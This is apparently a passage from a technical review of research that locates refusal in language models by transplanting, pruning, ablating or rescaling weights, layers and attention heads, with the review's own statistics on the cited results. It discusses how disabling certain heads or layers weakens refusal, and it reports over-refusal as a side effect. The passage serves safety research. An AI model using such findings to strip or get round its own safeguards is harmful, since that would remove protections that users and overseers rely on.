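| Last five layers | 4 | 2 | 7 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

They report no standard errors or significance tests. The statistics below are this report's own calculations from their published counts. A standard error is the typical size of a chance fluctuation, and researchers usually treat a difference of less than two standard errors as compatible with chance.

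The advantage of MLP weights over attention weights passes this test. On the 100-prompt set, MLP weights produced 61 refusals and attention weights produced 8, a difference of more than nine standard errors. The gap also exceeds four standard errors in five of the six smaller comparisons. The exception is the Llama pair on SGXSTest, where the difference between 4 refusals and 0 could be due to chance.

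The MLP sub-modules have about seven times as many weights as the attention sub-modules in the Qwen architecture and about four times as many in Llama, so copying all of them changes far more of the model. The result therefore does not show that an MLP weight matters more than an attention weight. A fair comparison per weight would copy MLP and attention groups of equal size.

Attention may also matter more than the eight refusals from copying it alone suggest. Copying every weight would turn the base into the aligned model, which refused all 100 harmful prompts during filtering and would presumably refuse nearly all of them again. Copying only the MLP weights gives 61 refusals, so the remaining weights, which include attention, must account for most of the other 39 once the aligned MLP weights are in place. For the Llama pair on SGXSTest, neither group produces many refusals alone, and about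 26 of the 30 refusals depend on weights outside the MLPs. The MLP weights and the rest of the model are therefore partly complements, in the sense used earlier.

Copying the MLP weights also transferred over-refusal. In the Qwen pair, the full MLP hybrid refused 11 of 30 harmless TwinPrompt prompts and 33 of 100 in the larger set. The attention hybrid refused none of the 30 and two of the 100. Zong and colleagues conclude that useful refusal and over-refusal are hard to separate at this level. However, the aligned model refused every prompt in both the harmful and harmless sets, so the MLP hybrid, which refused 61 harmful prompts and 33 harmless ones, distinguished between them better. Copying the second half of the layers gave a better ratio still, with 44 harmful prompts and seven harmless ones refused.

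For the Llama pair, the paper suggests that the transferred signal may be more selective, because the full MLP hybrid wrongly refused none of the five harmless TwinPrompt prompts. With so few prompts, that result is compatible with a true wrongful-refusal rate as high as 45%. The filter is better evidence of selectivity, because it found only five harmless TwinPrompt prompts that the aligned model refused and the base model answered.

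### Whether layers 8 to 11 stand out

Zong and colleagues next copied one MLP block at a time. These are the refusal counts out of 30.

| Pair and benchmark | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Block 6 | Block 7 | Block 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, TwinPrompt | 2 | 3 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1 | – |
| Qwen, SGXSTest | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 | – |
| Qwen, AdvBench | 4 | 7 | 10 | 7 | 9 | 5 | 5 | – |
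| Llama, TwinPrompt | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama, SGXSTest | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama, AdvBench | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Block 3, which covers layers 8 to 11, was the first pick in all six greedy searches, but it never led by more than one refusal. On SGXSTest, it tied on refusals with four other blocks in the Qwen pair and with all seven others in the Llama pair, and came first because of the tie-break on other safe answers. The published tables contain only refusals, so they do not show how large its lead in safe answers was. In the other four searches, Block 3 led by one refusal.

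A lead that small is weak evidence on its own. Across the three benchmarks for the Qwen pair, Block 3 had the most refusals, with 20 out of 90, followed by Block 5 with 15. If all seven blocks were equally effective, differences at least as large as those among their totals would occur by chance about 20% of the time. This calculation treats the counts as independent, but every hybrid answered the same prompts, so a paired analysis might be more sensitive.

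However, Block 3's repeated first place is some evidence that it has more effect than the other blocks. The 100-prompt set was a new test of whether Block 3 would come first again, and it did, with 13 refusals to Block 6's 11 and Block 2's 8. Its lead over Block 6 is less than half a standard error, and if all seven blocks were equal, it would still have had a one-in-seven chance of coming first.

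The agreement between the two model families rests on very few answers. Across all three benchmarks, the eight single-block hybrids in the Llama pair gave 720 answers, of which four were refusals, three of them from Block 3. If refusals fell on the eight blocks at random, a block named in advance would get at least three of the four less than 1% of the time. If one of Block 3's three answers had not been a refusal, the corresponding probability, of getting at least two of three, would be about 4%. The result needs repeating before anyone relies on it, because a single judgement can change it this much.

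Comparing halves of the network gives statistically stronger evidence, and in the Qwen pair it does not fit the idea that refusal is concentrated around layers 8 to 11. On the 100-prompt set, copying the second half of the layers gave 44 refusals, while copying the first half, which contains block 3, gave 24, a gap of about three standard errors. The Llama pair shows the opposite pattern. Copying the first half gave 18 refusals on TwinPrompt and 10 on AdvBench, and copying the second half gave none on either. These transplants include attention weights, so they do not directly contradict the single-block results, but they suggest that the depth at which most refusal transfers differs between the two pairs.

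Even if Block 3 is the strongest, it accounts for only a modest share of the refusals. On the 100-prompt set it produced 13 refusals, compared with 61 for all seven blocks together. If the blocks' effects were additive, the other six would contribute an average of eight refusals each. In the Llama pair, Block 3 alone produced 2 of the 21 refusals that the full MLP transplant produced on TwinPrompt, and 1 of 17 on AdvBench.

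### Whether layer 8 stands out within the block

For the Qwen pair, Zong and colleagues also tested every combination of the four layers in Block 3. They single out layer 8 because it gave the most refusals of any single layer on all three benchmarks. It gave 3 refusals on TwinPrompt, 5 on SGXSTest and 6 on AdvBench, compared with 7, 3 and 10 for the whole block. On each benchmark, though, the next-best layer was only one refusal behind.

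The experiments covered all 15 combinations of the four layers, so their data allow a better comparison than the single-layer counts. For each layer, one can count the refusals it added to each non-empty set of the other three. This gives 21 comparisons per layer across the three benchmarks.

| Layer | Refusals when copied alone, out of 90 | Average refusals added to a set of other layers |
|---|---|---|
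| 8 | 14 | 1.0 |
| 9 | 9 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 7 | 1.0 |
| 11 | 10 | 1.1 |

Layer 8 was no more useful in combination than layers 10 and 11. On TwinPrompt, copying layers 9, 10 and 11 gave six refusals, whereas copying layers 8, 10 and 11 gave two. Adding layer 8 to a set of copied layers lowered the number of refusals in five of the 21 comparisons and left it unchanged in another five.

The SGXSTest results may contain no information about individual layers. The 15 counts range from zero to five, and we would expect at least that much spread if all 15 hybrids had the same chance of refusing each prompt. Zong and colleagues interpret similar irregularities as evidence that layers interact. For example, copying layers 8 and 9 together produced fewer refusals than copying layer 8 alone. But with counts this small, one or two answers changing by chance would produce the same pattern.

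### What the greedy searches found

In the full greedy runs, each number in the table is the result after the search adds the next block to those already copied.

| Pair and prompt set | Order of blocks | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, TwinPrompt | 3, 5, 2, 6, 4, 7, 1 | 7, 11, 16, 17, 21, 24, 19 of 30 | 0, 1, 2, 2, 5, 9, 11 of 30 |
| Qwen, SGXSTest | 3, 6, 7, 4, 1, 5, 2 | 3, 6, 9, 13, 17, 18, 17 of 30 | 0, 2, 4, 3, 7, 8, 8 of 30 |
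| Qwen, AdvBench | 3, 6, 5, 1, 2, 7, 4 | 10, 17, 20, 23, 25, 24, 27 of 30 | – |
| Qwen, larger set | 3, 5, 6, 7, 2, 4, 1 | 13, 29, 42, 52, 54, 64, 61 of 100 | 1, 2, 7, 14, 18, 23, 33 of 100 |
| Llama, TwinPrompt | 3, 4, 5, 2, 1, 8, 7, 6 | 2, 4, 7, 12, 11, 10, 12, 21 of 30 | 0 of 5 throughout |
| Llama, SGXSTest | 3, 7, 2, 4, 5, 1, 6, 8 | 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 8, 4, 4 of 30 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1, 0, 3 of 18 |
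| Llama, AdvBench | 3, 2, 4, 5, 7, 1, 8, 6 | 1, 2, 4, 10, 11, 12, 12, 17 of 30 | – |

In both pairs, hybrids with many aligned blocks refuse far more than hybrids with one. For the Qwen pair, over-refusal rises too. The first four blocks in the TwinPrompt order raise refusals to 17 while adding only two over-refusals, but the remaining three add two refusals and nine over-refusals. Stopping early therefore looks attractive, although the blocks that should come first differ across the later benchmarks.

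Zong and colleagues list a separate block order for the harmless prompts (3, 4, 7, 6, 1, 2, 5), so in the two columns for the 100-prompt set, the over-refusal counts from the second step to the sixth appear to come from different hybrids than the refusal counts beside them. Only the first step (Block 3 alone) and the last (the full MLP transplant) are certainly the same model in both columns.

### Why the last block may only seem to reduce refusal

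Zong and colleagues focus mainly on the declines in refusals. In the Qwen pair, copying the last block lowered refusals from 24 to 19 on TwinPrompt and from 64 to 61 on the larger set. In the Llama pair, copying Block 6 lowered them from 8 to 4 on SGXSTest. They infer that some aligned blocks interfere with others, and that copying six blocks can work better than copying the full set.

These differences are about 1.5, 0.4 and 1.3 standard errors if the samples are treated as independent, but both hybrids in each comparison answered the same prompts. McNemar's test accounts for this by using only the prompts on which the two hybrids differ. If the added block has no real effect, a change in either direction is equally likely on those prompts.

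The published totals do not show how many prompts changed, but they limit how strong the evidence could be. The drop from 24 to 19 would be the strongest evidence if five refusals disappeared and no new ones appeared. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all five would go the same way with probability 0.06. The same calculation gives 0.13 for the drop from 8 to 4 and 0.25 for the drop from 64 to 61. These probabilities would be higher if some prompts also changed in the opposite direction, so none of the three declines would reach the usual significance threshold of 0.05, even with results for each prompt.

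Greedy search makes such declines more likely because of how it reports results. At each step it tests several hybrids and keeps the one with the highest refusal count, which is partly due to luck. Suppose two equally good hybrids each refuse 65% of prompts on average. On 30 prompts, the higher of their two counts will be about 1.5 refusals above the true average. For the best of seven such hybrids, the excess is about 3.5. The last step has only one candidate, so its count isn't inflated by selection. A search can therefore show a decline at the end even if the last block has no effect.

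This *selection bias* could explain the entire decline on the larger set. With 100 prompts and a true refusal rate of about 62%, the better of two equally good hybrids would score about 2.7 refusals too high, and the observed drop was three. The 2.7 is an upper estimate, because a model gives the same result almost every time on many real prompts, so luck matters less. The bias is too small to explain the whole drop from 24 to 19, but ordinary sampling error could explain the rest.

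The Llama run on SGXSTest shows how an unusually high count can create an apparent decline. Refusals rose from two to eight when the search added Block 1, then fell to four when it added Block 6. The only other candidate at that step was Block 8, which cannot have scored higher than four because the search chose Block 6. Adding either block would therefore have cut the count by at least half. Both could interfere with the blocks already selected, but the eight may also have been a lucky result.

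In the Qwen pair, the same six-block hybrid, with every block except Block 1, was best on both TwinPrompt and the larger 100-prompt set, which favours a real effect. Across the two sets, it refused 88 of 130 prompts and the full MLP transplant refused 80, but this difference is only about one standard error. The 100-prompt experiment also repeated the search on the new prompts instead of testing a set of blocks fixed in advance, so selection bias affects both results.

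### A late gain that selection bias cannot explain

The clearest sign that blocks interact is the effect of Block 6 in the Llama pair on TwinPrompt. Copied alone, it produced no refusals, and the search picked it last. Adding it to the other seven blocks raised refusals from 12 to 21, a difference of 2.4 standard errors. Selection bias would shrink this gain, because the 12 was the higher of two candidates' results, while Block 6 was the only candidate left at the last step.

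The search also shows that Block 6 added more refusals once Block 7 was in place. With six blocks copied, the hybrid refused 10 prompts, and only Blocks 6 and 7 remained. Adding Block 7 raised the count to 12, and because the search chose Block 7, adding Block 6 instead cannot have done better. Each block alone would therefore have added at most two refusals, but together they added 11. The two blocks are complementary, which violates the assumption of diminishing returns behind the standard greedy guarantee.

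This was the largest jump after the first pick in any of the 30-prompt runs, so luck probably contributed to its size. But the pattern was the same on AdvBench, where the seven-block hybrid without Block 6 also refused 12 prompts and adding Block 6 raised the count to 17. Over both benchmarks, refusals rose from 24 to 38 out of 60, a difference of 2.6 standard errors. Anyone who ranked the blocks by their separate effects would have dismissed Block 6 as irrelevant.

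Zong and colleagues describe the greedy order as a ranking of importance, but in this TwinPrompt run the last-ranked block, Block 6, produced the largest gain. Block 6 may be necessary for refusal in the full hybrid even though it is far from sufficient. The simplest check is to remove each block in turn from the full MLP transplant, which takes eight evaluations. One of these is already done, because the greedy run includes the hybrid without Block 6.

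### What would make the counts more reliable

The easiest improvement is to rerun the unchanged base and aligned models on the filtered prompts, with the same answer length as the hybrids. The base model's refusal count would give the true starting point, and the aligned model's would give the realistic maximum. If the Qwen base refused eight of the 100 prompts on a second run, Block 3's count of 13 would be a gain of five.

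A researcher could remove the selection bias from the reported scores by choosing the order of blocks on half of the prompts and scoring the chosen hybrids on the other half. For seven blocks, this adds seven held-out evaluations to the 28 of the search. The same split would allow a fair test of whether a particular six-block hybrid beats the full transplant, because the hybrid would not be scored on the prompts used to select it.

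Repeated sampling would reduce the randomness within each prompt. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at temperature 0.7, Larsen found that a single answer matched the majority label of five for 92.8% of prompts, and the majority of three answers matched it for 96.0%. Setting the temperature to zero raised the single-answer figure to 98.7%. Even at temperature zero, however, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave identical text in all five runs for only 17.6% of prompts, probably because of rounding differences on the hardware.

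More samples also mean more answers to label. A seven-block search with 100 prompts and five answers to each would produce 14,000 answers, too many to read in full. Automated labelling introduces errors too. Larsen compared two language models as judges and found that they agreed on 89.1% of answers. They disagreed most often about whether an answer was a refusal or a partial answer, and a count of explicit refusals depends on that distinction. Having a second human reader label a sample of answers, without knowing which hybrid produced them, would show how reliable the labels are.

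Repeated answers cannot make up for a small number of prompts. Paired tests help by cancelling out differences in difficulty between prompts, but they still need enough prompts on which the hybrids disagree. If two hybrids differ on a quarter of prompts and one refuses 17 percentage points more, as in the drop from 24 to 19, detecting the gap with 80% probability would take about 70 prompts. If they differ on 15% of prompts and the true gap is three points, as in the drop from 64 to 61, it would take about 1,300.

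## Removing or rescaling components

A transplantation study needs two matching models, one with safety training and one without. Researchers who have only the aligned model can instead remove some of its components, or make their weights slightly larger or smaller, and measure how its behaviour changes. These experiments test whether the components are necessary for safe behaviour rather than sufficient for it.

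Removing a component also deletes everything it does, including what it learned in pre-training, whereas a transplant changes only what differs between the two models. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared the two in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*. An aligned model given its base model's attention weights stayed almost as safe as before, but disabling a single attention head could weaken refusal considerably. Refusal therefore seems to use information that attention supplies, even if safety training hardly changed how attention supplies it. That could also explain why copying attention weights transferred so few refusals in the experiments by Zong and colleagues.

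### Pruning weights linked to unsafe answers

Si and colleagues try to find and remove the weights responsible for unsafe answers. They test mainly on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a chat model that still answers many harmful prompts. They collect the model's own answers, limited to 50 tokens each, use a classifier to label them safe or unsafe, and keep a varied sample of each kind.

They then score every weight with a version of *Wanda*, a method originally designed to make models smaller. Wanda multiplies the size of a weight by the size of the activations that reach it. For the weight $W_{ij}$, which connects input $j$ of a weight matrix to output $i$, the score is

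$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2$$

where $X_j$ lists the values of input $j$ at every token. A large weight gets a low score if its input is almost always close to zero. The calculation needs no backpropagation, so it takes little memory. Si and colleagues count only the tokens of the answer, because the unsafe behaviour occurs there and not in the prompt. They compute the score separately for unsafe and safe answers and take the ratio

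$$I_{ij} = \frac{S_{ij}^{\text{unsafe}}}{S_{ij}^{\text{safe}} + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

The weight's own size appears above and below the line, so it nearly cancels. The ratio mostly compares how active an input is during unsafe and safe answers, and all the weights that read the same input get almost the same value. (Si and colleagues print the activation term as a sum over whole token vectors. Taken literally, this would give every weight in a matrix the same factor, so their code presumably uses the standard form above.)

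In this study, a component is a single weight matrix. Si and colleagues score each component by standardising the ratios within it and adding up the highest 10%. Each greedy step prunes the corresponding 10% of weights from the highest-scoring component, and the search stops once it has removed at least 3% of the model's parameters.

This greedy search uses a proxy score instead of testing each candidate. Si and colleagues measure unsafe answers and usefulness only at the end, when they choose among the saved versions.

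| Version of Mistral-7B | Unsafe answers | Over-refusal | Utility (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 22.8% | 22.7% | 8.07 |
| One-pass pruning | 11.2% | 36.3% | 2.70 |
| Greedy search | 1.67% | 46.0% | 6.96 |
| Beam search | 1.17% | 46.0% | 7.13 |

The paper calls the unpruned model "Base", although it is an instruction-tuned chat model. Utility is another language model's rating of the answers to ordinary prompts.

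Pruning 3% of the weights in one pass, uniformly across the components, ruins the model. Greedy search keeps most of the utility, so it matters a great deal where the pruning happens. But Si and colleagues report no run that prunes randomly chosen components in the same stepwise way, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the unsafe-to-safe ratio and how much from confining the pruning to a few matrices.

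Pruning also doubled over-refusal. With beam search, the refusal rate on harmful prompts rose from 55.7% to 93.2%, so some of the safety gain probably comes from a stronger general tendency to refuse. The change in over-refusal varies between models. It rose from 42.5% to 65.0% in Gemma-7B but fell from 43.0% to 24.3% in a fine-tuned version of Llama-3-8B, where unsafe answers also fell from 20.2% to 3.67%.

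The results don't establish that beam search is safer than greedy search. Si and colleagues count 137 unsafe answers before pruning and 7 after beam search, which implies about 600 test answers. Greedy search would then have left 10, and a gap of three could easily be chance. Three of their sensitivity tests also appear to include the same default configuration, which leaves 1.67% of answers unsafe in one test and 2.17% in the other two. Greedy search took 455 seconds and beam search took 2,457. The size of each step made more difference than the kind of search. Pruning 1% of a component at a time left 7.50% of answers unsafe, compared with 5.00% when pruning 20% at a time.

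In Mistral-7B, the search pruned 27 components: 18 output matrices of attention sub-modules and nine second matrices of MLPs. The proportions were similar in two larger Mistral models. In the transplantation study, MLP weights mattered far more than attention weights. Both findings can be true, since weights that contribute to unsafe answers need not be the ones that transfer refusal. Si and colleagues break the pruned components down by type but not by depth, so their counts don't show whether the middle layers are special.

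### Removing attention heads and whole layers

Other searches remove parts of an aligned model to find out what its refusals depend on. Zhou and colleagues choose a group of attention heads by greedy forward selection. At each step they add the head that, when disabled together with those already chosen, most changes the model's internal representation of a set of harmful prompts. Llama-2-7b-chat has 1,024 heads, so choosing five takes 5,110 tests. Zhou and colleagues estimate that established methods that generate full answers would need about 850 GPU-hours, compared with 6 for theirs.

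This proxy measures how far the representation moves but not in which direction. A departure from the model's usual refusal could be a shift towards compliance or towards nonsense, and Zhou and colleagues assume it is towards compliance. In their experiments, ablating small groups of heads weakened refusal most. As the groups grew, the model began to produce meaningless strings, which they counted as failed attacks. A search that rewards any change cannot detect when the groups have become too large.

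Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing*, removed runs of consecutive layers and recorded which removals led a model to answer harmful prompts. They counted how often each layer appeared in those removals and called the most frequent ones safety layers. In all four models they tested, these layers were mainly near the start of the stack. They then edited these layers, along with some later ones, to make the models more resistant to jailbreaks.

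The count weights every layer in a run equally, even if only one matters. The location is also hard to interpret. Early layers help turn tokens into a representation of what the request means, and a model that no longer recognises a request as harmful may answer it even if everything that produces refusal is intact.

### Rescaling a range of layers

Li, Yao and colleagues make a gentler change by multiplying the weights in a run of layers by a constant close to 1, then measure how much more or less often the model refuses. A factor far from 1 disrupts the model's output.

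The search starts with the range of layers where the gap in cosine similarity between harmful and harmless prompts opens up. The next step is to count refusals on 721 harmless prompts that contain dangerous-sounding verbs. Counting refusals on harmful prompts is not sensitive enough, because a well-aligned model already refuses nearly all of them. For example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered nine harmful prompts whether layers 6 to 12 or layers 7 to 12 were amplified.

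The search moves the upper end of the range first, keeps the position that gives the most refusals, and then does the same for the lower end. For Llama-2-7b-chat, the search multiplied the weights by 1.15. Before scaling, the model refused 169 of the harmless prompts.

| Adjusting the upper end | Refusals | Adjusting the lower end | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers 9–12 | 187 | Layers 8–14 | 263 |
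| Layers 9–13 | 227 | Layers 7–14 | 268 |
| Layers 9–14 | 237 | Layers 6–14 | 297 |
| Layers 9–15 | 218 | Layers 5–14 | 189 |
| Layers 9–16 | 219 | Layers 4–14 | 202 |

The result is layers 6 to 14. Phi-3-mini already refused 270 of the prompts, so Li, Yao and colleagues instead scaled the weights down by a factor of 0.8 and looked for the largest drop in refusals. They found it at layers 11 to 15, where refusals fell to 149.

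The lower end of the Llama-2 range is better supported than the upper end. Extending the range from layer 6 down to layer 5 cuts refusals by 108, about six standard errors if the two counts are independent. Ending the range at layer 14 produces 19 more refusals than ending it at layer 15 and 10 more than ending it at layer 13. These differences are only about 1.1 and 0.6 standard errors, so a new set of prompts could move the upper boundary.

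The procedure can also miss the best range because, like greedy search, it never revisits an earlier choice. It fixes the upper end while the lower end is still at layer 9, but a different upper end might be better once the range starts at layer 6. The table covers ten of the 528 possible runs of consecutive layers in a 32-layer model.

The sudden drop at layer 5 is hard to explain. Li, Yao and colleagues argue that amplifying a layer unrelated to safety dilutes the influence of the safety layers, but one extra layer in a range of ten seems unlikely to dilute it enough to erase most of the effect. Amplifying layer 5 may instead have distorted the input to the layers above it. Because the score measures over-refusal, the method may also find layers that make a model more likely to refuse any request, whether or not they help it recognise harm. Li, Su and colleagues could not reproduce this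 stage.

### Damage mistaken for localisation

If removing a component leaves a model unable to write a sentence, the model will also stop refusing, even if that component wasn't responsible for refusal. Safety scores can be misleading on their own for a similar reason. One-pass pruning of Mistral-7B halved the rate of unsafe answers, but it also cut utility from 8.07 to 2.70.

The direction of the error depends on how the researcher scores garbled text. If the score is the number of explicit refusals, garbled text lowers it, so any component needed to write coherent text looks important for refusal. If the score is the number of harmful answers, garbled text counts as safe, so removing a component that supports refusal may appear to have no effect.

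Testing the altered model on ordinary tasks reduces the risk of mistaking general damage for a specific loss of refusal. Zhou and colleagues found that disabling the attention heads they identified lowered scores only slightly on five standard language tests, including BoolQ and WinoGrande. This makes general damage less likely, although a model that can choose between given answers may still be unable to write a coherent one. A stronger control would remove randomly chosen components of the same type, size and depth. If this reduces refusal just as much, the components found by the search are not specific to refusal.

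Removing a layer can also degrade a model's output for reasons that have little to do with what the layer contained. Each layer learned to work with the hidden states that the layers below it normally produce. When a researcher deletes a layer, the layers above it receive states unlike any they received in training, which alone may make their output poor.

Experiments with brief retraining indicate how large this effect is. Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, removed a quarter of a model's layers and then fine-tuned the rest. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the model averaged 60.5 when they carefully chose the layers that mattered least for the task, and 59.6 when they used a cruder criterion. Removing layers at random also gave competitive results. When they removed half the layers,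 the choice mattered much more, with averages of 42.2 for the careful choice and 20.5 for the random one.

A large drop right after removal may partly reflect a mismatch between the remaining layers that a little training can repair. But retraining is an imperfect test, because the remaining layers may learn a new way to do the task. Hinostroza and colleagues measured accuracy on reasoning and knowledge questions, and refusal might recover differently.

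### Later layers that compensate

Removal can also make a component look less important than it is. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) measured how much each layer directly contributed to the model's preferred next token in factual recall, then ablated one attention layer and measured again. A later attention layer often contributed more than before, which made up for some of the loss.

The study also identifies a second mechanism in late MLP layers, which normally reduce the score of the token the model currently favours. If an ablation weakens that token, the MLPs may reduce its score less, so the final output changes less than one would expect from removing the layer.

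*The Hydra Effect* finds this kind of backup even in models trained without dropout, a technique that might encourage it by randomly switching off parts of a network during training. Zhou and colleagues suspect that similar redundancy may have led their method to rate some safety-relevant heads as unimportant.

Compensation also changes a layer's importance during a search. Hinostroza and colleagues found that removing one layer can raise or lower the importance of another, so they recalculate every score after each removal, as in a stepwise backward search. They still call this greedy procedure suboptimal. However, a search that could backtrack would need far more evaluations, and pruning a quarter of Llama-3-8B already took 4.6 hours on average.

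### Replacing an output with zero or with a mean

"Removing" a component usually means replacing its output with something else, most simply zero. But a layer may add a roughly constant amount to the residual stream for every prompt, and later layers may depend on that constant. Zeroing the output removes both the constant and the information that varies between prompts. *Mean ablation* replaces the output with its average over a set of prompts, which keeps the constant part and removes only the variation.

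The result then depends on which prompts go into the average. Suppose a layer writes the value 10 into the residual stream for harmless prompts and 12 for harmful ones, and a later layer triggers a refusal whenever the value is above 11.

| Output of the layer | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | refused (12) | answered (10) |
| Set to zero | no refusal, perhaps nonsense (0) | perhaps nonsense (0) |
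| Mean over harmless prompts | answered (10) | answered (10) |
| Mean over harmful prompts | refused (12) | refused (12) |

Replacing this layer's output with its mean over harmless prompts correctly shows that refusal depends on the layer. With the mean over harmful prompts instead, the model still refuses every harmful prompt, so testing only harmful prompts misses this dependence. The test must also include harmless prompts to reveal that the model can no longer tell the two kinds apart.

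Results in real models also depend on such choices. Zhou and colleagues disabled heads in two ways, by making a head attend equally to all earlier tokens or by shrinking its output almost to nothing. In Llama-2-7b-chat, the ten most important heads under one method hardly overlapped with the ten under the other. A head with uniform attention still passes on information but can no longer select the relevant words, while a head with a tiny output passes on almost nothing. As a check, they also replaced a safety head's output with the mean of all the heads and reached a similar conclusion about the effect on ordinary tasks. Researchers who list safety heads therefore need to state how they disabled them, and a head that appears under several methods is a stronger candidate than one that appears under only one.

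### Cosine similarity as a shortcut

Testing every removal is slow, so many pruning studies estimate a layer's importance from the cosine similarity between its input and output. If the two vectors point in almost the same direction, the layer seems to do little. Hinostroza and colleagues pruned a quarter of Llama-3-8B this way in about nine minutes on average. Li, Yao and colleagues instead used cosine similarity to compare the states of two prompts at the same layer.

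One experiment removed each of 28 middle layers from three models and measured the change in accuracy on ten datasets. The correlation between how much a layer changes its input and the change in accuracy when it is removed was −0.46 for Pythia, −0.23 for Mistral and −0.15 for OLMo. As expected, removing layers that change their input more tends to reduce accuracy more, but the relationship accounts for only about 21%, 5% and 2% of the variation.

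Cosine similarity also gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases. This measure is strict, since being off by one place among 28 counts as an error, and random ranking would be wrong 96.4% of the time. The failure rate was 53.6% when counting only substantial errors. For example, layer 16 of OLMo barely changes the direction of its input, yet removing it lowers accuracy by an average of 66%.

Hinostroza and colleagues prove that, for any dataset of distinct inputs, one can construct a transformer that answers everything correctly but gets everything wrong when the layer that changes its input least is removed. In their construction, this layer makes a tiny change that later layers amplify, while other layers make large changes along dimensions that do not affect the answer. Refusal could work similarly, since a small shift along one direction among thousands may be enough to trigger it.

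Measuring the actual loss also shows that a layer's importance depends on the task, which cosine similarity largely misses. Removing layer 14 of OLMo reduced accuracy by about 41% on a set of math problems and by about 1% on a set of coding problems. Removing layer 23 of Mistral improved accuracy by about 25% on the math problems and reduced it by about 6% on the coding problems. A ranking of layers based on general text or school-style questions is therefore a poor guide to which layers matter for refusal.

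## Scoring components with gradients

Cosine similarity is a poor guide to a layer's importance partly because it ignores what later layers do with the layer's output. Gradients take this into account. A component's gradient measures how much the model's final output would change if the component's output changed slightly. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train neural networks, computes the gradients of all components in one backward pass, so a researcher can score a whole model without building any hybrid or ablated versions. But copying or removing a component is more than a slight change, so the gradient may predict its effect badly.

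### The first-order estimate and saturation

Let $M$ be a number calculated from the model's output, such as the probability of a refusal, and let $a$ be the output of one component. An intervention that changes $a$ to $a + \delta$ has the effect

$$\Delta = M(a + \delta) - M(a).$$

Close to its starting point, a smooth function is almost a straight line. The *first-order estimate* treats it as exactly straight and multiplies the slope by the change:

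$$\hat{\Delta} = \nabla_a M(a) \cdot \delta$$

For an ablation that sets the output to zero, $\delta = -a$.

The estimate fails when $M$ is *saturated*, meaning that it has reached a level where small changes no longer affect it. Suppose the probability of refusal is

$$M(a) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a-4)}}$$

and the component outputs 12 on harmful prompts. The model then refuses with probability 0.9997, and switching the component off lowers this to 0.018. The component is responsible for almost the whole refusal, but its estimated contribution depends on where the researcher takes the slope.

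| Component's output when measuring the slope | Slope | Estimated contribution | True contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (normal) | 0.0003 | 0.004 | 0.98 |
| 4 (steepest point) | 0.25 | 3.0 | 0.98 |
| 0 (switched off) | 0.018 | 0.21 | 0.98 |

This particular problem disappears if $M$ is the logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. Here the logit is $a - 4$, which is linear in $a$, so the first-order estimate of its change is exact.

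Saturation also occurs inside the network, where changing the final measure does not help. An attention head gives each earlier token a score and converts the scores into weights that sum to one. If a token's weight $\alpha$ is small, its slope with respect to the score is also about $\alpha$. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), the weight becomes large only once the score rises by about $\log(1/\alpha)$. For $\alpha = 0.001$, a rise of 6.9 brings the weight to about 0.5, but the first-order estimate predicts a gain of only 0.007. *AtP\** (2024) corrects this by calculating the change in attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network.

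### Four gradient-based scores

*SNIP*, a pruning method, scores single weights. It imagines a switch on each weight and asks how the loss $L$ would respond to turning the switch down. For the weight $W_{ij}$, the score is

$$s_{ij} = \left| W_{ij} \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} \right|$$

This score is the absolute value of a first-order estimate of how much $L$ would change if the weight were set to zero, so it does not show whether the loss would rise or fall. In safety work, $L$ is typically the loss on refusals of harmful prompts, so a high score means that removing the weight should change how well the model predicts those refusals. The score does not show whether SNIP would select the same weights on a different dataset.

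*Attribution patching* scores activations. It takes a component's output $a$ on one prompt and its output $a'$ on a matched prompt, and estimates the effect of replacing one with the other:

$$\hat{\Delta} = \nabla_a M(a) \cdot (a' - a)$$

If the pair is a harmful prompt and a similar harmless one, a component that behaves identically on both prompts scores zero, however important it is to the model.

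*Integrated gradients* (IG) avoids relying on the slope at one point. It averages the slope along a straight path from a baseline $x'$, often zero, to the actual value $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial M}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + t(x - x')\bigr)\, dt$$

If only one component moves along the path, the result exactly equals that component's true effect. Implementations approximate the integral with a few points. In the refusal example, four evenly spaced points give 1.005, close to the true effect of 0.98.

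When several components move together, IG divides the total effect among them. In the earlier model, layers 9 and 20 each add one unit of a refusal signal, and one unit is enough for refusal. The slope at the normal setting is zero for both layers, but IG on the joint path from zero gives each half the credit. It would do the same if the model needed both layers. Like Shapley values, IG therefore shows that both layers matter but cannot distinguish substitutes from complements.

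*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) starts with the output score and passes it backwards in shares. If a unit computes $y_j = \sum_i W_{ji} x_i$ and has relevance $R_j$, the inputs receive

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{W_{ji}\, x_i}{y_j + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(y_j)} \, R_j$$

where the small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. For example, if two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to a unit with relevance 8, they receive 6 and 2. Attention and other nonlinear operations need rules of their own. In a network with only linear layers and ReLU units, which turn negative numbers into zero, LRP with $\epsilon = 0$ equals gradient times activation. The methods therefore disagree mainly because they treat nonlinear operations differently.

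### How accurate the estimates are

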